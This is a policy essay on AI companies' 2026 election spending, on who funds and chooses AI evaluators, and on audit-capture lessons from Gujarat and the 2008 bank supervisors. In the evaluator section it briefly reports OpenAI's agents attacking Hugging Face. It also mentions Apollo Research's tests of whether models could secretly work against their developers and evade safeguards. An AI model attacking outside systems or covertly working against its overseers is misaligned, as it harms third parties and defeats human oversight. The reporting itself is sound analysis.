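Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 but barred it from using the donation to influence federal elections. The gift was therefore not election money, at least not directly, although Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, and many other journalists treated it as such. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* later revealed the restriction, which Anthropic disclosed only after the newsletter asked whether the gift complied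 with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

The restriction probably matters less than it appears. US tax rules, as lawyers usually read them, let this kind of nonprofit spend just under half of its money on election campaigning. If Public First Action raised $60 million from other donors, it could spend almost $30 million on campaigning. Adding Anthropic's $20 million for public education would raise the total budget to $80 million and the campaigning limit to almost $40 million, even though none of Anthropic's money would pay for election advertisements.

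Anthropic's staff faced no such restriction. The bipartisan super PAC had raised $4.9 million by the end of September, and Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists about $3.2 million of it from Anthropic employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Much of the network's other money is harder to trace. Jobs and Democracy raised $20.7 million in the same period, $15.4 million of it from Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). The network therefore hides most of its own donors, although it campaigns for transparency from AI companies. The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, has asked the FEC to act against Think Big and American Mission, which belong to the other network, for allegedly concealing whom they paid.

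### Why the totals differ

Press reports of what the networks raised and spent can differ by a factor of three or more, mostly because they count different things.

Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That figure includes groups that do not report to the FEC, and NDTV Profit describes the money as committed, so some of it may never have arrived. Public First Action's figure of $80 million, reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), also comes from the group itself. FEC records are more reliable but cover less. *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages from the independent tracker Citation Needed, add up independent expenditures, meaning money spent to support or oppose a federal candidate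 without coordinating with any campaign.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by the network's own account | over $140m (April) | $80m (June) |
| Spent on the midterms, as reported after the vote | at least $54m | over $63m (own figure) |
| Independent expenditures in FEC records | $37.3m | $23.3m |

The gap between the second and third rows presumably reflects spending on issue advertising, state races, running costs and gifts to other committees. Public First, for example, gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who was running for Congress.

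Another error is to add up the receipts of committees in the same network, which counts transfers between them twice. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that $24.5 million of the $25 million Think Big had raised by mid-October came from Leading the Future. Reports also conflict on Anthropic's share of the $80 million. Scripps News puts it at half, but a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the company had given nothing after its first $20 million, which would make its share a quarter.

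The networks account for only part of the political spending by people with a stake in AI. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, put more than $445 million into the election outside both networks. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). These donors have many interests besides AI law, so it would be wrong to count all of this spending as an attempt to influence AI policy.

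### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the state's RAISE Act and then ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future named him its first target. Think Big spent about $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of the network's independent expenditures. Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million for him by Transformer's count and $13.2 million by Citation Needed's. Both trackers use FEC data, so the difference probably comes from how they combine early reports with later ones.

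Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June. With 85 per cent of the vote counted, Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, had 39.1 per cent to Bores's 35 per cent, according to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that collected local and national reporting on the race.

Leading the Future could claim a victory, but its part in the result is uncertain. Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. Together with Think Big's $8.2 million, that slightly exceeded the AI money supporting Bores. Some observers thought the attacks helped Bores by letting him run as the industry's enemy. The four-point margin was small enough for Think Big's spending to have mattered, but there is no way to know whether it did.

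The seat went to Lasher, another co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, whom the industry had not targeted in the same way (WYSU, 2026). By the time of the primary, Governor Hochul had already secured a weaker version of the act. Leading the Future supported that version but still opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger one, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. The $8 million spent against Bores makes more sense as a warning to other legislators than as an attempt to keep supporters of state AI laws out of Congress, since it benefited another co-sponsor of the same law.

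After the race, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million amid protests from OpenAI employees. In October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

### The November results

According to NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future backed (85 per cent) won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided at the time of its count. Ten of the 17 that Public First backed (59 per cent) won. This seems to favour the industry's side.

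But a network can raise its win rate by backing people who were going to win anyway. Suppose 40 of 48 candidates are in safe seats, each with a 97 per cent chance of winning, and the other eight are in even contests. The expected number of winners is 40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5, or about 43, even if the network's money changes no votes. These probabilities are invented, but Leading the Future put much of its money into safe races. In Texas, American Mission spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, who both won their primaries outright. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* describes those races as never close. The Intercept's analysis of FEC records, as summarised by HR NEWS, found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

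Leading the Future did badly in competitive races. In the general election it spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, at between $4.1 million and $5.2 million depending on the count. She lost a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two Republican House candidates, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, each received more than $500,000 from American Mission and lost, as the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports. Public First also backed several Republicans who lost, including Scott Singer in Florida. The winner of that race, Jared Moskowitz, was a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed in the primaries.

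These defeats, like the easy wins, are weak evidence of how much money matters. Democrats gained seats across the country, and no plausible amount of advertising would have saved every Republican. A better test would compare similar candidates with and without the networks' help, ideally in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and cannot choose by party. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, because it thought the money worked better there. Al Olszewski, who lost a Montana primary by 30 points after a super PAC in the network spent $877,000 on his opponent, told the Los Angeles Times that a grassroots candidate could not compete. But advertising alone is unlikely to explain so large a margin.

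### What political money buys

Money could shape AI law by changing who sits in Congress, by getting legislators to listen to donors, or by discouraging legislators from acting. Election results are evidence mainly about the first.

A candidate who wins with the AI industry's backing may not vote as the donor hopes. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, wants federal guardrails. Many of the advertisements also never mention AI, so they give winners no mandate on it. One praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies.

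Research on Congress suggests that contributions seldom buy votes directly. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and congressional votes. In roughly three-quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. A legislator's party, beliefs and voters explained far more of how the legislator voted. Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so simply comparing contributions with votes overstates the influence of money.

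This finding is limited because most of the studies covered recorded votes, while an industry may care more about whether a clause is removed in committee, as SB 1047's perjury clause was, or whether a bill reaches a vote at all. The review also predates super PACs, which grew out of court decisions in 2010.

There is better evidence that donors get access. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill. All of these members had given money to political campaigns, but only about a third of the requests described them as local campaign donors. The rest described them as local constituents. Because the researchers randomly assigned which description each office received, any large difference in response was likely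 to come from the word "donors", and not from the offices or the visitors.

| Who agreed to meet the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior policymaker, including the above | 5.5% | 18.8% |

The top row is based on about a dozen meetings, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The experiment covered one organisation and one bill, and it did not measure whether the meetings changed anyone's vote. The offices also did not know how much the visitors had given. A network that has just spent $1 million on a member's campaign may well get more attention than an ordinary donor, but the experiment did not test that.

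Access is most useful to a group that wants to stop legislation. A federal bill must pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Supporters have to win at every stage, so an opponent can stop a bill by persuading a few people at any one of them. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation could not pass without 60 Senate votes.

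Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure, because when it works, bills are never introduced. It could also be the cheapest, since every legislator considering an AI bill could watch the one campaign Think Big paid for against Bores. Bores said that the donors had "decided to make an example" of the race. A proposal to make chief executives personally liable would be especially vulnerable, because it needs a legislator willing to sponsor it and threatens the people who can finance such a campaign.

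The November results weakened this threat. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won seats with Public First's help. In exit polls, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members now fear voters more than pro-AI money. No study has yet tested whether legislators sponsored fewer AI bills after the attack on Bores, so the size of the deterrent effect is unknown.

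Public First's money can protect some legislators from such attacks, but much of it also comes from people who work in AI. Critics cited by Citation Needed suspect that Anthropic supports rules that would benefit its own business. Even if they are wrong, competition between the networks protects only policies that one side's donors want. In 2024, Anthropic asked California to remove the perjury clause, so a legislator who proposes personal penalties for executives cannot count on help from either network. Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC that opposes candidates backed by the industry, might be more likely to help. It spent more than $1 million against Flint and a similar sum against Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman, and both candidates lost.

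### Plans for the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and several have said they intend to act on AI. Senator Ed Markey promised so many subpoenas that technology executives would "need to plant new forests". Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants the House majority to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Valerie Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and won her primary with $1.6 million from Public First's network. She has promised federal transparency and accountability standards.

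These are statements of intent, and none is a bill to make executives liable. Investigations are easier to deliver, because a congressional committee can usually issue a subpoena by majority vote, without the president's agreement. Documents and sworn testimony could show what an executive knew before a model's release, making a breach more likely to come to light. But Congress cannot prosecute, so federal criminal charges would still have to come from the Justice Department, which has so far gone to court against a state's AI law.

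## Who pays and chooses the people who check AI companies

Congress can subpoena a company's records once members suspect something has gone wrong. Before then, outsiders learn about a frontier model mainly from government institutes and private evaluators. How far anyone can rely on these evaluators and institutes depends on who funds and selects them, what the developer lets them see, and whether they can publish their findings or demand to see more.

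| Body | Who funds it | Who selects it | Access to models | Power to publish or compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Congress | Commerce Department | By agreement with the developer | Can publish, cannot compel |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | British government | By agreement with the developer | Publishes some results, cannot compel |
| EU AI Office | EU budget | European Commission | By legal right | Can demand information, and the Commission can fine |
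| METR, a nonprofit evaluator | Mainly donations | Usually the developer it examines | Negotiated for each job | Publishes on agreed terms, cannot compel |

### Government institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is publicly funded, so it doesn't rely on AI companies for money, but it does rely on their cooperation. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that CAISI has no mandate to make companies report AI incidents or to take enforcement action if they don't.

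In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. They met the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and its allies were still asking for its release in September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see how the administration wants to oversee AI before Congress writes its own rules. While the framework stayed secret, outsiders could not tell what the reviewers were looking for or what would happen after a bad result.

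Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 with £100 million of government money. It is not a regulator, and a developer that disliked one of its reports could refuse to hand over the next model.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act it can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new to have much of a record, and the company pays the fine, not its executives.

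### Evaluators whom the developers invite

METR, a Californian nonprofit, tests what frontier models can do and whether developers can control them. It says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. It therefore depends on developers more for permission than for money. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to review and approve the text. METR said this was not true of the other reports on its website. Readers knew about the condition but could not know what the approval had changed.

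Evaluators sometimes publish findings that embarrass a developer. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examined what the agents had done. Both published reports on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own, and METR called its work a "brief independent investigation". But neither had a legal right to OpenAI's records, so they needed the company's permission to investigate. OpenAI also had less to lose by then, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. An evaluator that finds a problem nobody else knows about is in a weaker position.

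Mehta proposes a way of counting outside testing that takes both access and independence into account:

credited hours = hours worked × independence × access

The access factor is 1.0 for an evaluator who can inspect the model's internals, 0.7 for one who can retrain it, 0.4 for one with generous use of the developer's programming interface, and 0.2 for one who can only send it ordinary queries. On these figures, which Mehta calls illustrative, 500 hours of ordinary queries count the same as 100 hours with full access if the evaluators are equally independent. A developer's own testers usually score well on access but badly on independence. Outside evaluators have tended to have the opposite problem, and Mehta notes that even national institutes often get less access than internal teams.

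The companies have promised to close this gap by letting evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would match it. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four groups, as described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

- Apollo Research will test whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
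- METR will carry out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training.

Depending on the job, the evaluators can see source code, training data and intermediate versions of a model, and can question the engineers responsible. This is far more access than most outsiders have had, so it raises Mehta's access factor. It does little for independence, because OpenAI selected all four groups and decides what each evaluation needs. Goodfire will publish its discoveries, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in 2025.

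### The White House accord

OpenAI also presented these agreements as a step towards meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. President Trump signed the two-page accord on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. A company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorised hacking, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator should then make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

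The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the deal provides for no government-appointed auditor or single method of testing, and the signatories will meet to work out the standards. A company can therefore choose its auditor and help write the standard that the auditor applies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI assurance and she would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work.

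A weak standard can make even an honest audit useless. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. In many of the policies, the company says only that it "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", so an auditor could hardly find that it had broken its promise. California's SB 53 may encourage this vagueness, because companies can be fined for violating their own policies and can reduce that risk by promising less.

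These scores measure what the companies wrote down, and what they actually do may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues also found that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The signatories could therefore agree on a much stronger common standard without inventing anything new.

The government's follow-up has been slow. Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported the next day that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers.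 According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, but did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting. Two of the task force's officials will run a working group on the accord, and another will build a system for companies to report incidents.

On 3 December the task force met the signatories and set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates given in a White House statement.

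| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place; aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The White House announced no penalty for missing a date. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a company's broken public promise as deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force, but he would have to choose to bring such a case.

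The board committee may turn out to matter most for personal liability. A written audit report to directors would make it harder for them to say they had not been warned, if a prosecutor or claimant could obtain the report.

### Audits under state law

SB 315 in Illinois provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. A fixed schedule stops a company from inviting auditors only when it expects a good result, but it does not settle who should choose the auditor. Under the vetoed SB 1047, each developer would have hired its own auditor.

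California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and allow the public to report their misconduct. A register could expose auditors with a record of bad work, though a developer could still look for the most lenient auditor on it.

New York has gone further towards separating who pays for oversight from who chooses the overseer. The amended RAISE Act puts a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets the office charge large developers for its costs, as the department already does with banks and insurers. Developers would still pay, but they could not withhold payment over a finding they disliked or switch to another overseer.

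### Why a paid auditor may be lenient

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that writes a critical report. Without lying or taking a bribe, the auditor can favor the company by running fewer tests or giving it the benefit of every doubt. In other industries, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis, and Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

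A simple model shows when honesty would pay. Suppose that an auditor makes the same profit from each client, and that a client always leaves after a bad report. If the auditor instead hides the problem, it keeps the client unless the government discovers the deception and revokes its licence, in which case it loses every client. Honesty is then the better choice only if

probability of losing the licence × number of clients > 1

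An auditor with 100 clients has enough reason to stay honest if dishonesty carries a little over a 1 per cent chance of losing its licence. With six clients, the number of companies that signed the accord, the chance must exceed about 17 per cent. With one client, no probability is high enough. But if the client cannot replace the auditor, an unfavourable report costs the auditor nothing, so even a tiny risk of losing the licence is enough.

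Real auditors also care about their reputation and professional standards. METR's donors presumably want candid reports, and METR could lose their support if it hid a problem. But an evaluator funded by donations can still lose access to the next model, which is a threat similar to losing funding.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Factories used to choose and pay these auditors themselves. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

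Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not pick a friendly one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
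3. Staff from engineering colleges returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Auditors working under the old rules reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but repeat readings at the same factories showed that 59 per cent did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all the pollutants in the study, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 per cent of readings.

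Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely, which would bring the 29 per cent down to roughly 6 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the factories under the new rules, so their incentives, rather than their skill or character, must explain much of the difference. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a moderate amount compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. Gujarat later made random assignment part of its own audit scheme.

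The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Copying only the random assignment, for example, might have a much smaller effect.

Two obstacles also make the result harder to apply to AI. A second team can repeat a pollution reading and compare it with a legal limit. Whether a model would deceive its developers is much harder to measure, and evaluators have no agreed limit for it. A second evaluator might still be able to repeat checks of narrower claims, such as whether a safeguard blocks a known attack, if the developer kept the exact version of the model that the first evaluator tested.

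The other obstacle is enforcement. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, so an honest report put the factory's owner at risk. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), which describes a second experiment with the same regulator, suggests that more information does not always help. Duflo and her colleagues doubled the rate of inspections at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, partly because the regulator's own inspectors were already finding the worst offenders.

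### Which AI arrangements have these features

No current AI arrangement combines all the main features of the Gujarat scheme, and none assigns evaluators at random.

| Arrangement | Can the developer choose or refuse the checker? | Is the checker's funding independent of the developer? | Does a second body repeat the checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External auditor under the accord | Yes | No, the company hires it | Not required |
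| METR | Yes | Mostly | Not required |
| CAISI and the UK institute | It can refuse | Yes | Occasionally, through joint tests |
| EU AI Office | No | Yes | It can appoint outside experts |

The EU AI Office comes closest to being independent of the developer, which can neither choose it nor exclude it. OpenAI admitted four groups at once, which provides some of the benefit of repeat checks because one group may notice what another missed. But the groups have different tasks, so none of them will systematically verify another's results.

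The signatories of the accord could adopt the missing features without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund and let an outside body draw an evaluator for each company from a list. Another evaluator could then rerun a sample of the tests. Few groups can test a frontier model, and companies would worry about showing their secrets to outsiders. Confidentiality agreements and a right to object to an evaluator with a proven conflict of interest would ease some of that worry, but deciding who belongs on the list is a harder problem.

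### Private regulators under licence

In *Regulatory Markets*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy the services of one of them. They argue that legislatures cannot turn broad goals into technical requirements fast enough, and that industry standards leave political choices to people nobody elected. Under their proposal, a government would set the result it wants, such as a low rate of fraudulent transactions approved by a bank's AI system. The regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving it, perhaps with software that automatically samples the bank's transactions.

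The proposal deals with capture by making the government check results. If a private regulator's clients approve too many fraudulent transactions, the government can revoke the regulator's licence, however friendly the regulator is with its clients. This works well when failures are frequent enough to count. A government could compare fraud rates every month, but a catastrophe caused by a frontier model might happen once in decades or never, and until then a lax regulator's record would look as good as a strict one's. Private regulators would also have very few frontier AI companies as customers. In the model above, a regulator with only two or three customers would have to face a very high chance of punishment to stay honest. Hadfield and Clark do not claim that regulatory markets suit every circumstance.

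Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary scheme in which government would authorise several private bodies to certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. These bodies would examine the whole firm, including its internal practices, because individual models change almost weekly. Ball prefers competing bodies to one central regulator, which any single interest group could try to capture.

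Competition among certifiers makes the whole system harder to capture, but it also makes it easier for a developer to avoid a strict certifier. A developer could choose the most permissive one and still receive legal protection, so the scheme depends on the government's willingness to revoke a certifier's authority. Developers would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers if revocation also ended the legal protection of every developer the certifier had approved. Ball says his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but someone in government would still have to use them.

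California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, closely resembled this design. The attorney general would have approved the certifying bodies, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some injury and property claims. Fathom, an organisation where Ball is a fellow, backed the bill. People harmed by a model whose certifier had been careless would have a weaker right to sue. The scheme would therefore weaken a check that works without an agency in exchange for oversight that depends on one.

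### When politicians control the evaluator

A publicly funded auditor does not need to please a client, but ministers or legislators may decide what it examines. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and, as Mehta describes, redirected it towards standards and innovation. Its evaluations now concentrate on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. An elected government is entitled to change an agency's priorities, so this is not in itself regulatory capture, but it shows how quickly a public evaluator can stop examining a category of risk.

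Politics can also influence which companies face public scrutiny. In 2024, the American and British institutes published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025, CAISI published a highly critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. There are innocent reasons to evaluate DeepSeek's models, which were widely used and which anyone could download without the developer's permission. Still, officials who want American companies to win a race with China have little reason to publicise those companies' failures.

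Private evaluators face political pressure as well. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much research on AI risk. The criticism deserves an answer, because shared funders and friends can give evaluators similar blind spots. But a government that approves evaluators could exclude those whose findings it dislikes.

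Some of the companies' leaders also have influence over politicians, including Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, the election donors who signed the accord for OpenAI and xAI. If the White House appointed the accord's auditors, the companies would no longer choose them directly, but donors to the governing party's campaigns could still try to influence the choice. A levy fixed by law, like New York's, would protect an evaluator's budget better than an annual appropriation. The evaluator would also need a legal duty to publish its findings, because officials could otherwise withhold them from the public.

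## The 2008 financial crisis: supervisors and rating agencies paid by those they judged

New York's plan to charge AI developers for their oversight follows an old arrangement in banking, where many US supervisors are funded by fees from the banks they examine. But a bank can often switch supervisors and take its fees with it. Before 2008 these supervisors had far more power than any American AI evaluator has today. They could read loan files, fine a bank and remove its executives. The crisis therefore shows how much strong legal powers achieve when the agency holding them depends on the companies it oversees.

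### How a bank chose its supervisor

A US bank needs a charter, or licence to operate, and the type of charter determines which agencies supervise it. In the 2000s, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised banks with national charters. State-chartered banks had both a state and a federal supervisor. Thrifts, which mainly make home loans, could choose a federal charter under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which Congress created in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis.

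The Office of Thrift Supervision received no money from Congress. Its *Annual Report* shows that 90 per cent of its funding came from assessments on thrifts and their parent companies. A thrift's fee depended on its size, condition and complexity, so the agency would lose the most revenue if a large thrift switched to another supervisor. Defenders of letting banks choose their supervisor say that it protects them from arbitrary treatment. Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned in 1974 that it encouraged "competition in laxity".

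Countrywide Financial, the country's largest mortgage lender, moved its bank from the OCC to the OTS in March 2007. Countrywide executives later told the Washington Post that the OTS had presented itself as the less antagonistic regulator. The switch is a clear example of a company choosing its overseer, but it can't explain most of Countrywide's bad lending. The company had already made many of the loans that ruined it before the switch, and it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America only ten months afterward.

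### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual was the largest institution the OTS supervised, with more than $300 billion in assets. It supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue from 2003 to 2008. Thrifts paid $267.3 million in assessments in 2008, so a share of that size would have been between $32 million and $40 million.

In 2005 the bank's managers shifted from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages to riskier loans. They estimated a gain of 1.5 per cent on the sale of a subprime loan, made to a borrower with a poor credit record, but only 0.19 per cent on a fixed-rate loan. The bank let many borrowers state their income without proving it. In 2007 it had 14 employees to oversee more than 34,000 outside mortgage brokers.

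OTS examiners noticed these problems. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) counted 545 findings in the examiners' memoranda from 2003 to 2008. Yet every year from 2001 to 2007 the OTS gave the bank an overall rating of 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, the rating for a fundamentally sound bank. The inspectors general called this "difficult to understand".

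*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a bipartisan report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations under Carl Levin and Tom Coburn, found that managers at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had held back their staff. One examiner tried to restrict loans for which Washington Mutual checked neither income nor assets, but the regional office overruled him. In 2006 the federal agencies drafted joint guidance on whether borrowers could afford their full payments once low introductory rates ended. The OTS used Washington Mutual's data to argue for looser standards. The bank calculated that complying would cut its loan volume by a third and decided to delay. Other agencies expected immediate compliance, but the OTS gave its thrifts more than a year.

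The OTS obstructed another overseer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and would have had to cover losses if the bank failed. From 2006 the OTS limited the number of FDIC staff on site and refused to let them review loan files. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that a bank was high-risk before it could see more of the bank's records, but it needed those records to show this. The FDIC could have taken enforcement action on its own, but it had never done so against any bank. One senior official told the Senate investigators that this was because the other agencies would have seen it as "an act of war".

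The OTS first lowered Washington Mutual's overall rating in February 2008, after a quarterly loss of $1 billion. It did not obtain an agreement requiring the bank to correct all the examiners' findings until 7 September, 18 days before it closed the bank. The FDIC immediately sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase for $1.9 billion. The sale spared the insurance fund any loss, but the bank's shareholders still lost money.

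The evidence that fees caused this leniency is circumstantial. The Senate investigators concluded that the OTS treated banks as constituents. In an internal email of May 2007, an OTS official described Washington Mutual's chief executive, Kerry Killinger, as "my largest constituent assetwise". An FDIC employee wrote in 2008 that OTS staff at all levels knew of the bank's political clout within the agency. But none of these emails shows an official protecting the bank to keep its fees. In 2005, the examiner in charge gave a different reason for the leniency, writing that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" while the bank had not suffered serious losses.

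### The backdated capital at IndyMac

The OTS's western regional director let IndyMac, another large thrift, falsely record $18 million of capital as having arrived by 31 March 2008. The money was part of $50 million that IndyMac's parent company put into the thrift on 9 May. Without the $18 million, IndyMac's capital ratio would have been 9.98 per cent, according to American Banker's *OTS Official Suspended for IndyMac Backdating*, just below the 10 per cent needed to count as "well capitalised". IndyMac would then have needed the FDIC's permission to keep taking deposits through brokers, which supplied $6.3 billion of its funding.

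IndyMac failed two months later, costing the insurance fund an estimated $10.7 billion. The OTS director, John Reich, argued that the $18 million was a relatively small factor. It probably did not cause the failure, since it was less than 0.2 per cent of the eventual loss. But the backdating hid a warning sign and meant IndyMac did not have to ask for the FDIC's permission.

The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) describes five similar cases. In one, the agency's senior deputy director told regional staff to have the thrift backdate the contribution. In three others, the OTS let the false entries stand, although it discovered one of them too late to require a correction. It made only one thrift reverse the entry. An OTS spokesman said the cases amounted to "a piece of paper in a file", because the entries would have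 been acceptable if the parent companies had signed promissory notes in time (International Business Times' *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating*).

### Ratings paid for by the issuer

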